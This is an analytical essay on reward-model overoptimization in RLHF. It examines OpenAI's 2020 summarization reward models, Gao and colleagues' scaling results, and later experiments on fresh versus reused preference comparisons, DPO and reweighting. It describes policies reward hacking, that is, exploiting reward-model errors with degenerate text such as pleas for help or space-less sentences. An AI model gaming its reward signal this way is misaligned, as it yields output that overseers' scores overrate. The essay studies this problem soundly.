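In each formula, the first term is the gain from optimizing and the second is the loss from the reward model's errors, which grows faster. For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. The second distance is $e$ times the first, so in KL terms it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as far. If the formula holds over that range, a policy that peaks at 10 nats will have lost its whole improvement by 74. For best-of-N, the corresponding KL factor is 4.

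Training a small reward model (12 million parameters) on more comparisons raised the true scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. One pass through four times as many labels helped substantially, but four passes through the same labels brought no improvement.

Gao and colleagues got this result without fresh comparisons. They labelled pairs of outputs once and did not update a reward model as its policy drifted. In the 2020 project, rm4 had both more labels and fresher ones than rm3. More labels alone should have made rm4 harder to exploit, so an improvement over rm3 would not by itself show that fresher labels helped.

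In the same study, Gao and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties and found that the penalty did not change the true score at a given drift. It only made the policy stop drifting sooner. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings, and their simulated labeller made no random mistakes. If the result also holds for human labels, the penalty in the 2020 project kept the policies from drifting to where the reward model failed, but did not make the reward model more reliable at smaller drifts.

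### The earlier reward model against the final ones

One experiment in the 2020 paper compares a reward model from before the last round with the final ones. The researchers used the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model to generate up to 2,048 summaries of a post, kept the one a given metric ranked highest, and had people judge the results. The metrics were ROUGE, the final reward models at both sizes, and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 75% as much data. The earlier model is presumably rm3, which had 73% as many labels as rm4.

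Stiennon and colleagues used the experiment to show that ROUGE was a poor target. Summaries optimized for ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those optimized for any reward model, and at a much lower quality. The researchers drew no conclusion about the difference between the earlier reward model and the final ones.

The experiment could not have shown much about drift in any case. Best-of-2048 corresponds to a KL of only 6.6 nats, and reaching the final policy's 18 nats with best-of-N would take about 180 million samples per post. Best-of-N needs much less KL than PPO for the same effect, so 6.6 nats is a fair amount of optimization, but the phrases that appeared when PPO over-optimized rm3 would hardly ever come up.

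Even a clear advantage for rm4 would have been hard to interpret. Between the two rounds the researchers also improved the training settings and cleaned the data, and they increased the number of labels by 37%. The effect of the extra labels can be estimated roughly from another experiment in the paper. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. On this trend, the move from 47,145 labels to 64,709 is worth

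$$1.1 \times \log_2\frac{64{,}709}{47{,}145} \approx 0.5$$

percentage points. Going all the way from rm1's 10,790 labels to rm4's total is worth about 2.8.

So a gain of much more than half a point between rm3 and rm4, on the same held-out comparisons, would need an explanation other than the number of labels. The paper doesn't report the two models' accuracy on the same comparisons, or explain how the researchers chose the smaller sets. If they drew them at random from the whole pool, the proportion of fresh comparisons stayed constant and the trend isolates the effect of the number of labels. If they took the labels in the order they arrived, the larger sets also had a higher proportion of fresh comparisons, which may account for part of the 1.1 points.

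Held-out accuracy is also a flawed measure because it is an average over pairs like those already collected, whereas PPO pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates. Two reward models could both be right about 70% of held-out pairs, but one of them could overrate pleas for help, which would only show once a policy had learned to produce them constantly. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and number of labels. But they drew the labels for all of those reward models in the same way, so they did not test whether this holds when the outputs people compare are chosen differently.

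### Agreement about the trained policy's summaries

The researchers also tested the final reward models directly on a policy that had trained against one of them. They collected pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter final policy, at 14 nats of drift, and counted how often the reward models preferred the same summary as a labeller. They did the same for two supervised models. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model at the same sampling temperature, so differences in overall quality between models did not affect the comparison. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with a labeller, with standard errors.

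| Judge | 1.3-billion supervised model | 6.7-billion supervised model | 6.7-billion final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 60.4 ± 5.9 |
| 6.7-billion reward model | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 2.1 |
| 1.3-billion reward model | 65.8 ± 2.0 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 |

The larger reward model agreed with labellers seven or eight percentage points less often on the trained policy's summaries than on the supervised models'. Labellers also agreed with each other less often there, by eight to ten points, so the reward model's lower agreement does not necessarily reflect the distribution shift that Ziegler and colleagues had worried about.

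The likely reason is that the pairs were harder. Training had removed many of the obvious faults, so labellers were often choosing between two decent summaries with different small defects. In one comparison that the researchers picked at random, the post is by a vet assistant who has tried everything against fleas. Only a drug called Comfortis has worked, but the writer worries about its side effects. One of the final policy's summaries lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to. According to the other, nothing has worked and Comfortis "is not a long term solution". Both get the drug wrong, and reasonable people could disagree about which error is worse.

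A perfectly calibrated reward model would also agree with labellers less often on such pairs. If one summary scores 0.85 points higher than the other, the model predicts that 70% of labellers will prefer it. If the difference is only 0.5, it predicts 62%.

How much of the reward model's decline do harder pairs account for? A simple model gives an idea. Suppose that each pair has one summary that most labellers would prefer, that a single labeller picks it with probability $p$, that the reward model picks it with probability $q$, and that their mistakes are independent. Then

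$$2A_{\text{labellers}} - 1 = (2p-1)^2, \qquad 2A_{\text{reward}} - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

where $A_{\text{labellers}}$ is the rate at which two labellers agree and $A_{\text{reward}}$ is the rate at which the reward model agrees with one labeller. For the larger supervised model's summaries, this gives $p$ = 82% and $q$ = 81%. For the final policy's summaries, it gives $p$ = 73% and $q$ = 77%. On these assumptions, labellers became much less consistent, while the reward model's ability to find the majority choice declined only slightly.

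By the same calculation, the smaller reward model did worse, at 77% on the larger supervised model's summaries and 66% on the final policy's. ROUGE fell from 61% to 50%, no better than chance, so harder pairs can't fully explain the drop for every judge.

The estimate for the larger reward model is imprecise because the 60.4% rate of agreement between labellers has a standard error of nearly six points. Moving that rate by one standard error in either direction gives a $q$ between 72% and 91%. The reward model's agreement fell by about three standard errors and the labellers' by only about one and a half, so only the first drop is statistically secure. The researchers' own agreement rates also suggest that the pairs were harder. They agreed on only about 65% of pairs when both summaries came from the same policy trained with PPO, compared with about 80% when one was human-written and the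 other came from a supervised model.

The check can also miss overoptimization, because it only tests whether a reward model can rank two summaries from the same policy. Given two of the 250-nat summaries, rm3 might well have preferred the one that described the post more accurately, while scoring both far above any sensible summary.

Disagreement among labellers makes fresh comparisons more expensive, because the number of labels needed to establish which of two summaries people prefer is roughly proportional to $1/(2p-1)^2$. By the estimates above, the final policy's pairs need twice as many labels as the larger supervised model's. Fresh labels cover the text that the reward model most needs to judge, but they are noisier. Differences in taste don't account for all of the noise, since the researchers agreed about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed with one another.

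### The missing comparison

The 2020 project did not isolate the effect of fresh comparisons. That would have required a second reward model trained on as many labels as rm4, all on the starting model's outputs, and a policy trained against it in the same way. The project's final policies were very good, but it had combined fresh comparisons with larger models, a supervised starting point, better-trained labellers and more careful instructions.

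One of the four reviewers of OpenAI's NeurIPS paper took it to claim that offline human feedback was better than online feedback, and asked, "But is this tested?" The project did not test this. Stiennon and colleagues moved to batches and began working more closely with labellers in the same project, and they never tried either change alone. Another reviewer wanted the 2019 system included in the experiments, and a third asked how the quality and diversity of the training pairs affected the reward model. The published paper has no experiment that compares the two systems or varies the diversity of the pairs.

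The first reviewer asked about batched and continuous collection, both of which include fresh comparisons. A good answer would have shown which method works better, but not whether labelling only the starting model's outputs would have done just as well.

A second set of 65,000 comparisons would have been hard to justify. The training set had taken thousands of hours of labelling, and the researchers said that time and expense had kept them from collecting another baseline they wanted, an equally large set of high-quality human-written summaries.

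The released data may contain the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. The rm3 policy at 19.0 nats and the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy at 18.0 had the same starting model, size and penalty coefficient. The training data include 208 comparisons between the rm3 policy's summaries and human-written ones, enough to estimate its win rate with a standard error of about 3.5 points. OpenAI also released the evaluations of the final policy. But those evaluations used the policy's most probable token at each step, while the training comparisons may have used random sampling, which would put the rm3 policy at a disadvantage. The comparison would also reflect changes to training settings and data cleaning.

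The researchers could have run a cleaner test without buying new training labels. In 40,650 of rm4's comparisons, neither summary came from a PPO or best-of-N policy. They could have trained one reward model on these and another on 40,650 comparisons drawn at random from the full set, about 15,000 of which would have involved optimized summaries. Using the same settings for both, they could then have trained policies at several penalty coefficients and paid labellers only to judge the results. If the two sets of policies had done equally well at 4 nats, but those whose reward model was trained without optimized summaries had done worse at 19, the likely cause would have been the kind of text that labellers compared.

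## Later experiments that compare fresh and old comparisons directly, 2022–2026

The 2020 project never trained a second reward model on an equal number of comparisons of unoptimized text. Anthropic ran a similar test on a chat assistant in 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 human comparisons of an early model's replies. They trained another on a mixed set of the same size, drawn equally from those comparisons, comparisons of best-of-N replies, and comparisons of replies from recent RLHF policies. They trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed set. This is good evidence for the 2020 practice of adding fresh comparisons to old ones, but the mixed set also covered more kinds of model,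 so its variety may have helped as well as its freshness.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, that most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and some from PPO policies. This mix continues the 2020 pattern but doesn't show whether a larger share of PPO outputs would have helped.

Most of the later experiments described here use models as labellers, which makes hundreds of thousands of fresh labels affordable. Many also don't use a reward model.

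### Labelling the policy's outputs at every step

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the policy that PPO would reach if it ran to perfection, in which each output's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving that formula for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + c(x)$$

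where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared, so the two-way loss of 2020 becomes

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

with $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the other. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred summary 148 times as probable as it was, while leaving the other unchanged, the implied score difference is 0.5 and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers it is 62%.

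When the comparisons are old, a PPO policy still trains on text it has just written, and only the judgements behind its reward model are old. A DPO policy with a fixed dataset trains on old text as well. Giving DPO fresh comparisons therefore changes both the text and the judgements, so the result can't be credited to the judgements alone.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment on the Reddit summaries in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. At each training step it wrote two summaries of a post, the much larger PaLM 2-L chose between them, and the policy trained on that choice immediately. The researchers compared this with DPO on the dataset's existing human comparisons, and repeated the experiment with two related losses, IPO and SLiC. Human raters scored the final policies' summaries from 1 to 5.

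| Loss | Fresh labels won | Tie | Old labels won | Quality, fresh | Quality, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

The policies trained with fresh labels wrote longer summaries, which raters tend to favor, but DPO with fresh labels also scored higher among summaries of similar length.

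These margins are large, but the two policies differed in both the labeller and the number of labels. With Gemini Pro as the judge, the policy with fresh labels overtook the other after 4,000 steps. By then PaLM 2-L had labelled 512,000 pairs, at 128 per step, which is about eight times the number of comparisons in the 2020 paper. The other policy had to reuse its comparisons, and its win rate dropped sharply at around step 3,500, which Guo and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

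The benefit of fresh comparisons depended on which model labelled them. When the smaller PaLM 2-XS judged the fresh summaries instead of PaLM 2-L, average quality fell from 3.95 to 3.41, slightly below the 3.46 of the policy trained on old human comparisons.

Another of their tests is closer to the question of 2019. They had trained a reward model on PaLM 2-L's preferences for use with ordinary reinforcement learning. In this test, they used that frozen reward model instead of PaLM 2-L to label the current policy's summaries for DPO. The training method and the original source of the preferences were the same, but the resulting policy won less than 30% of the time against the policy trained with PaLM 2-L's direct labels, again as judged by Gemini Pro.

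One would expect that if the reward model became unreliable as the policy drifted, but also if it had been a poor copy of PaLM 2-L from the start. Measuring how often the reward model and PaLM 2-L agreed, on both the starting model's summaries and later ones, would help separate these explanations. Guo and colleagues thought retraining the reward model during the run was feasible but would make training more complicated and expensive.

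Their results point the same way as the 64–36 preference for continuous collection in 2019. But the researchers cite Ziegler and colleagues for the view that collecting fresh labels is crucial. The 2019 team held that view at the outset but did not confirm it in its style tasks. The newer experiment included no retrained reward model, so it does not address the choice between continuous and batched collection.

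### A new policy trained on another project's comparisons

By contrast, the reward models in Hugging Face's reproduction of the 2020 project learned only from OpenAI's released comparisons, which included no outputs from the policies being trained. The largest policies did well, but two runs with 1-billion-parameter policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. These two policies had learned to write sentences without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

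The comparisons used to train those reward models included many PPO summaries, but these came from OpenAI's policies, which tended to write differently. Comparisons that are fresh for one policy do not necessarily protect another from overoptimization. A weak reward model also contributed, since the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes.

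Hugging Face also measured how often its reward models agreed with people on each numbered batch of OpenAI's validation comparisons. Accuracy did not fall on higher-numbered batches. If the numbers follow the order of collection, those batches should contain more text from optimized policies, which might be expected to make them harder for a reward model. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy ranged from 63% to 77% and averaged about 70% on the first eight batches and 71% on the last eight. The smallest reward model was at chance on batch 11 (51%) but reached 77% on batch 13.

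We can learn little about drift from this, because the batches differ in much more than age. The validation comparisons cover 241 pairings of source policies, versus 47 in the training data, and some pairings are much easier to judge than others. A breakdown by source policy and drift would be more informative.

### Reweighting old comparisons

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider whether old comparisons can replace fresh ones. They first argue that collecting more of the same comparisons may never be enough. They treat overoptimization as *covariate shift under misspecification*. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule for judging them stays the same. Misspecification means that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces the labellers' preferences exactly.

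Suppose that a summary's quality depends only on its amount of detail $t$ and equals $2t - t^2$, so that detail helps up to $t = 1$ and hurts after that. Suppose also that the reward model can only represent linear functions of $t$. If the starting model's summaries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is $t + 1/6$, and the policy learns to add detail. Once its summaries are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best-fitting line is $-t + 13/6$, which slopes downward. More labels between 0 and 1, however many, would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise. If the reward model could represent the true curve, enough labels between 0 and 1 would reveal it, and the shift in the policy's summaries would do no lasting harm.

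Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but the argument applies whenever they can't match the labellers perfectly. In that case, the best available reward model for scoring the current policy's outputs is the one fitted to comparisons of those outputs. This gives a formal basis for the worry about distribution shift that led Ziegler and colleagues to collect labels during training, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

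Fresh comparisons would solve the problem, but Ackermann and colleagues wanted to avoid their cost. Instead they gave more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes. The correct weight for a comparison is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)\,\rho(y_l|x)}$$

If the preferred summary is three times as probable under the current policy as under the starting model, and the other is half as probable, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. The labeller's choice doesn't affect the weight, because a labeller would judge the same two summaries the same way whichever model wrote them. With unlimited old comparisons, this weighting would give the same reward model as unlimited fresh ones.

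The weighting breaks down quickly at a realistic amount of drift. At 10 nats, a typical output of the policy is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. A pair of such outputs would have a weight of about 485 million, and the starting model would write such a pair roughly once in 485 million attempts, so a dataset of 65,000 comparisons would almost certainly not include one. The error bound that the researchers prove has the same problem, because it grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels. A maximum weight ten times as large therefore requires about a hundred times as many labels for the same bound.

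They therefore flattened the weights. In their language-model experiments, they used

$$w' = \left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, and $10^{0.001}$ is 1.0023, so no comparison can count for more than 1.0023 times its normal weight. A comparison with a true weight of $10^{-17}$ still counts for about 0.96. These weights are so close to equal that the retrained reward model learns from nearly the same data as the original.

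The method nevertheless outperformed ordinary PPO. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, standing in for human labellers, labelled 278,496 pairs of Reddit summaries, all written by the starting model. After every 100,000 episodes, the researchers trained a new reward model on the reweighted pairs. They also reset PPO's value function, which estimates the score to expect, and from then on measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model. Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the Skywork model rated the final summaries above human-written ones 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%.

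A further experiment, with one run per variant, shows where the improvement came from:

| Training method | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the penalty, while keeping the original reward model, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The penalty had evidently kept the policy from producing good summaries that the original reward model could already identify. Lowering $\beta$ in ordinary PPO also helped, but less.

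The other 4.2 points may not come from the weights at all. A second reward model trained on the same labels will have somewhat different errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's errors has to find new ones. Ackermann and colleagues don't report retraining on the old labels without weights, which would test this. Their trials of other settings don't suggest that stronger weighting helps. With a similar base model and no cap on the weights, an exponent of 0.001 gave a win rate of 74.3%, 0.003 gave 70.0%, 0.01 gave 74.3% and 0.03 gave 72.2%, against 64.4% for ordinary PPO. Chance could also account for part of the 4.2 points, since repeated runs in the main experiment varied by two or three points.

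The policy did better when the researchers replaced the reward model after 100,000 episodes than after 25,000 or 50,000, perhaps because the value function needs time to adapt to each new reward model. This result favors the long rounds of 2020 over the 19 refits of 2019, but the experiment added no new labels, and the 2019 system may not have reset its value function.

The researchers also tried an earlier method that retrains the reward model on the current policy's outputs without anyone judging them. It samples ten outputs per prompt, groups them by meaning, and labels one from the largest group as better than one from another group. On the Reddit summaries, policies trained this way averaged 57.1%, below ordinary PPO, and results varied widely between runs. This is probably because the largest group contains whatever the policy already tends to write, so the method labels outputs with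 the policy's usual faults as better. New outputs help correct a reward model only if they are judged independently of the policy.

The main lesson for the 2020 project is that a frozen reward model can support more improvement than a single run of PPO gets from it. The experiment doesn't show how well fresh comparisons would have worked, because every label was on the starting model's outputs.

### Policies that learn more from other models' outputs

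Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found several exceptions to the assumption behind all of this, that the current policy's outputs are the best ones to compare. They trained chat models with DPO in two iterations. In each, the policy learned either from pairs of its own current outputs or from pairs that various other models had written for UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts. Both sets of pairs used the same prompts, and a small model called PairRM labelled both. GPT-4 then judged the policy's answers to 805 test prompts against GPT-4's own.

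The table shows the length-adjusted win rate before and after an iteration. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the policy's outputs to those of the other models before that iteration.

| Policy | Before | After other models' outputs | After its own outputs | Own outputs preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
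| Zephyr, already trained on other models' outputs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Zephyr, already trained on its own outputs | 13.7% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 58% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |

Llama-3 improved more from training on its own outputs than on other models' outputs. Phi-2, a much weaker model, got slightly worse when trained on its own. Zephyr benefited more from other models' outputs at first, and later from its own.

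Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the policy rarely writes a good answer, so comparing two of its answers teaches it little about what a good one looks like. It needs varied examples, even if they come from other sources. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the policy already writes good answers and gains most from high-quality pairs, which can now come from its own answers.

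To find out which stage a policy is in, they measure how often the labelling model prefers the policy's outputs to those of other models. A score above half means the policy is in the fine-tuning stage. (Their formula puts the other models' wins in the numerator, but their algorithm and conclusions require the policy's wins there.) The rule predicted the better source of training data in 14 of 15 DPO comparisons across five models. The exception was Zephyr after training on its own outputs, which scored 58% but still learned more from other models' outputs.

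Freshness explains only part of these results. The researchers also trained Zephyr on outputs from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback answers but less varied. Without any earlier preference training, this raised Zephyr's win rate to 13.5%, almost the same as training on its own outputs. After one iteration on UltraFeedback, training on Llama-3's outputs raised the win rate to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for more training on UltraFeedback and 33.3% for training on Zephyr's own outputs. Training on another model's outputs therefore produced more than half of the apparent advantage of fresh outputs.

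There are good reasons to doubt that the finding fully carries over to retraining a reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text, so a weak policy that trains on a stronger model's answers is partly imitating them. A reward model only learns to score such answers, and PPO still has to find them by sampling from the policy. The reward model must also score the policy's own outputs accurately, even when they are poor, or PPO will exploit the errors.

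The experiment also differed from the 2019 one in the data it compared. Ziegler and colleagues' fixed dataset contained the starting model's own outputs, which Sun and colleagues would class as the policy's own data in the first iteration. Sun and colleagues instead compared the policy's own data with text by other models, many of them stronger than Phi-2. None of their runs reused comparisons of the starting model's outputs in the second iteration, so they did not test whether those comparisons had become outdated.

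The need for contrast probably does carry over, since many comparisons of the 2019 starting model's outputs probably included no accurate summary. Comparisons with human-written summaries, which the 2020 project used heavily at first, supply the missing examples. Starting with these was sensible under the stage rule, because even a large supervised summarizer beat the human-written summaries only 43% of the time, which puts it in the injection stage. The final policies beat them 61% and 70% of the time and would have had more to gain from comparisons of their own outputs. This is only a plausible reading, because the rule is for DPO and nobody in the study tested it on the method OpenAI used.

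The study therefore suggests that fresh comparisons are not always better, at least for weak models trained directly on preferences. The Phi-2 evidence is not strong on its own, since differences of one or two points on 805 prompts could partly be noise.

### Fresh judgements from an expensive expert

If fresh judgements do help, the practical question is how few are enough. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) studies this using plans for AI alignment research experiments, which are much harder to judge than Reddit summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the policy that writes the plans and the everyday reward model. Claude Opus 4.5, which can reason at length before scoring, stands in for an expert whose time is scarce. It writes a detailed report on a plan, and the everyday reward model receives the report but not Opus's reasoning.

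The researchers compare this with training on the expert's score for every output, which they treat as the best but impractical result, and with training on the cheap model's scores alone. They measure how much of the gap between the two their method recovers and how many expert judgements it uses. A written report can explain what is wrong with a plan, while a comparison in 2019 or 2020 recorded only which output a labeller preferred, so a single report may correct a reward model more than a single comparison does. The two baselines differ in who judges the outputs, not in how old the outputs are, so they don't test the 2019 claim about freshness. They are more relevant to the expense of expert labels, which both OpenAI projects had to ration.
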